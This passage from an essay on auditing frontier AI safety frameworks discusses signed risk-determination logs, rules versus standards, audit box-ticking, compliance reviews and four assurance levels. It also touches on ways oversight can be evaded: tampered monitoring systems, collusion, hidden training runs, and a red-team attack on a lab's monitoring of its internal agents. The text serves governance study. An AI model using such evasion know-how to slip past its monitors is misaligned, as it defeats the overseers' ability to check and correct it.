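Lindqvist's disagreement leaves a dated objection that the company can't later deny having received, but it doesn't block the release. If it did, the developer would have a reason not to appoint people like Lindqvist. Some reviewers may still keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why employees withhold concerns from outside reviewers, including fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change and pay that depends on the company's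 success. These reasons would apply at least as strongly to a signed log entry.

A release can meet all five conditions and still carry an unacceptable risk. If the chief safety officer had cited all three results, Heron 5 would have met them, even if Lindqvist was right that the filter was too weak or the biology test was a sham. A safe release would also fail the conditions if one reviewer signed an hour late.

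The rewritten rules would also take fairly little extra work to follow. According to the Future of Life Institute comparison, signatories of the EU Code must already record their key risk decisions with justifications, keep the documentation for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office on request. A signatory should therefore already have most of the documents and would mainly need to log their hashes on time.

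### How much of today's frameworks is measurable

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

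The scores were much higher for decision procedures than for limits:

| Criterion | Scores of the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| Protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 10 score 50% or more |
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 8 score 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scores above 10% |
| Definition of the risk the developer will tolerate | All score below 25%; the best is Meta, with 22% |

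No developer defined its tolerance by both the severity and the probability of harm. xAI came close on severity, citing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but gave no probability. Most developers used words like "severe" and "acceptable". A monitor could therefore check whether a developer followed its stated process for reaching a decision much more easily than whether the decision is within any limit.

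The reviewer's signature would be new for many of these companies. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less on whether anyone has the job of challenging management's decisions. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

These scores are a rough guide to what a log can test. A framework can score badly because it leaves out a topic, or score well because its threshold is clear, even if that threshold is far too high. The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgment, and several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were scored.

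Newer assessments give little evidence that frameworks have become more measurable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. *Silent Revision* counted 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds and found that numbers repeatedly disappeared, as xAI's two limits did. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gave no company more than a C+, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the index's grades also cover matters such as documented harms. Garg and colleagues counted how many conditions in HIPAA a program could decide, but none of these assessments does the same for safety frameworks.

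### The argument for testable rules

The argument for rewriting judgment rules is that outsiders can enforce only what they can test, and they can't test most of what frameworks require. Developers and lawmakers should therefore make more of those requirements testable.

Taken literally, the first premise is false. Courts enforce duties such as reasonable care by hearing evidence and deciding afterwards, and California's attorney general can subpoena internal documents. The premise is closer to the truth for customers, journalists and watchdog groups, who have no such powers. They could, within days, compare xAI's dishonesty rate with its limit. By contrast, more than three years passed before journalists with internal documents reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without its safety board's clearance.

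The second premise is probably true of the most important duties, since few developers define acceptable risk. It is less clearly true of frameworks as a whole, because many of their duties concern procedures, reports and dates.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the testable version still protects people. The five conditions are a different rule from "release only if the risk is acceptable". If a developer kept only the conditions and deleted the original rule, it could release a model that its whole panel considered too dangerous, as long as the chief safety officer signed and the log included the panel's objections. The argument therefore supports adding testable rules to the judgment rule much more strongly than it supports replacing the judgment rule with them.

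### What a rule costs to write and to apply

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, and standards, which get much of their content afterwards from a judge. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for the court that judges them later.

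This suggests a simple test. If a rule costs R more to write than a standard and saves g each time someone applies it, it is the cheaper choice after n uses if:

`n × g > R`

Suppose experts would need 2,000 extra hours to agree on a numerical limit for acceptable risk, and the limit would then save 100 hours per release. It would take 20 releases to recover the time spent. One developer might take years to make that many releases, and by then the tests behind the limit would probably be obsolete. A rule requiring a signed determination might take ten extra hours to draft and save two hours each time someone checks whether the developer made a decision. Five checks would recover the drafting time, and checks by any outside monitor count toward the five. Based on time alone, there is a good case for using rules for the procedure and a standard for the risk itself.

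A fixed limit would block some safe models and let through some dangerous ones, because its drafters can't foresee every case. But Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer can check whether a signature is missing, but may not know what the chief safety officer will consider acceptable.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how precise a law is from when someone supplies the detail, which suggests an option in between. A developer could keep the word "acceptable" in its framework and use a hashed plan to commit to numerical limits for each model just before testing that model. The limits would then suit the current tests, although the developer would still choose them.

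### Auditing as ritual

The British accounting scholar Michael Power criticised the spread of auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The paperwork may then have little to do with the work, or the work may change to suit the paperwork. In either case, people can feel reassured by the audit but learn little from it.

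The five conditions are open to this criticism because they test only the paperwork around a decision. The chief safety officer could sign the same text for every release, and the panel members could click "agree" within a minute. Homewood and colleagues similarly worry that compliance reviews may become box-ticking if the commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour.

There is some evidence that developers' public documents and their conduct can differ. *Silent Revision* finds that developers announce new safeguards more readily than weakened ones. This fits better with research on organisations that show outsiders a formal structure different from what they do, though the study doesn't infer intent. It also considers that specialists who write a changelog may miss changes outside their own area, but this would not explain why weakened commitments go unmentioned more often.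 The study warns that developers could satisfy its proposed duty to list every material change by marking every edit without showing which ones matter.

A log can at least reveal some checks that have become a formality. If a panel has filed 60 views in three years without one disagreement, or if ten determinations have the same wording, a reader has reason to be suspicious. Monitors can also limit their verdicts to what the log shows. They can write "the developer recorded a risk determination before release" instead of "the developer complied with its safety rules", which could lead people to believe that somebody checked the risk.

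### Effort moves to what monitors check

Developers may also spend more time on the recorded steps and less on everything else. A safety team has limited time before a release, and a missing signature would embarrass the company immediately, whereas a weak biology test might never be discovered. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors, too, can easily examine what is most legible instead of what is most relevant to risk.

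The same thing could happen to laws. Seth and Sankarapu argue that commercial speed, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour surface-level evidence. They expect that once one law accepts such evidence, later laws will copy it. They present this as a likely pattern and don't claim to have proved it.

The main reply is that a quick test leaves reviewers more time for hard questions. A program can check the five conditions in less than a second, so a reviewer who would have spent two days collecting dates and signatures can spend that time investigating whether the newer attacks on Heron 5 were realistic. This works only if somebody employs reviewers to do it, and the developer would have less reason to pay for them if a regulator treated a log that met the conditions as sufficient.

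Unpredictable checks would also help. If outside experts examined one in five determinations, chosen at random after the release, the developer couldn't know in advance which biology test they would read, so it would have a reason to do all of them properly, including the parts that no program checks.

### Reviewers with access

In a compliance review, an independent organisation examines whether a developer follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. They suggest that the developer first translate its commitments into controls, meaning specific policies, processes or technical measures. One objective is that a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. Their example controls for this objective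 include two named monitors and a quarterly review of possible threats. The reviewer then marks each control as implemented or not.

This resembles rewriting "acceptable" as five conditions, but a reviewer has far more than a log. Homewood and colleagues list board minutes, internal reports, approval emails, interviews, meetings, system logs and tests of the model itself. A reviewer could ask Lindqvist why they disagreed and whether anyone answered the objection. Interviews can also uncover problems that employees haven't reported to their managers.

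Compliance reviews have their own weaknesses. A reviewer may go easy on a large client to keep its business. Giving reviewers access also creates security risks, so Homewood and colleagues recommend measures such as tracking which files reviewers open. And if the framework says only that the risk must be acceptable, a reviewer has to interpret "acceptable" or report that they can't determine compliance.

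Some developers have committed to such reviews. Stelling and colleagues report that the Emirati company G42 promised annual external audits, while Anthropic promised approximately annual reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's framework requirements.

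### Four levels of assurance

How much a reader can rely on an audit depends on what the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; model access and some documents | Glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
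| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, test logs and interviews | Selective reporting and careless safety work | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; any system or decision | Most concealment | Tampered monitoring systems and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

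The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. According to the proposal, level 3 was very difficult and level 4 infeasible with the methods available in January 2026.

A level 2 audit could settle much of what Heron 5's log leaves open. The auditors could repeat some of the tests, read the biology questions, interview the panel and check whether the company released the same model it tested. One of the proposal's sample conclusions for this level is that auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A log reader could confirm the order of the recorded steps, but not the evaluations.

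Access to a developer's systems can reveal problems that log entries don't. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A log entry stating that the monitoring was active could have been true throughout. But even with access, outsiders can lack the evidence or time to answer the main question. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

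### How a log narrows an auditor's work

Suppose the chief safety officer had cited all three results for Heron 5. A program would confirm the dates, citations, signatures and views, leaving only the question of whether the risk was acceptable. An auditor could divide that into smaller questions, such as whether an 81% success rate is enough and what Lindqvist objected to. The auditor could use the hashes to check whether these were the same reports the officer had cited.

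A log could also help an auditor choose what to examine. If a developer made 40 risk determinations in a year, the auditor could read every case with a dissent, a late entry or less than a day between the last test and the approval, plus five others chosen at random. The random cases matter because a developer that knew the criteria could make sure its worst decisions showed none of these signs.

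The auditor can check what the log alone can't show, especially whether it is complete. Records of computing use may reveal a large training run or an internal deployment with no matching log entry. At level 4, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for tamper-evident logs across the developer's whole infrastructure and independent teams that try to defeat them.

An auditor may still disagree with the developer about the risk. If the auditor concluded that Heron 5's filter was too weak, the log would contain two signed judgments that contradict each other, and the formula wouldn't determine which one counts. Charnock and colleagues recommend referring serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, eventually to a government body. A deadline rule could require the board to answer within 14 days, and a monitor could check that it did.
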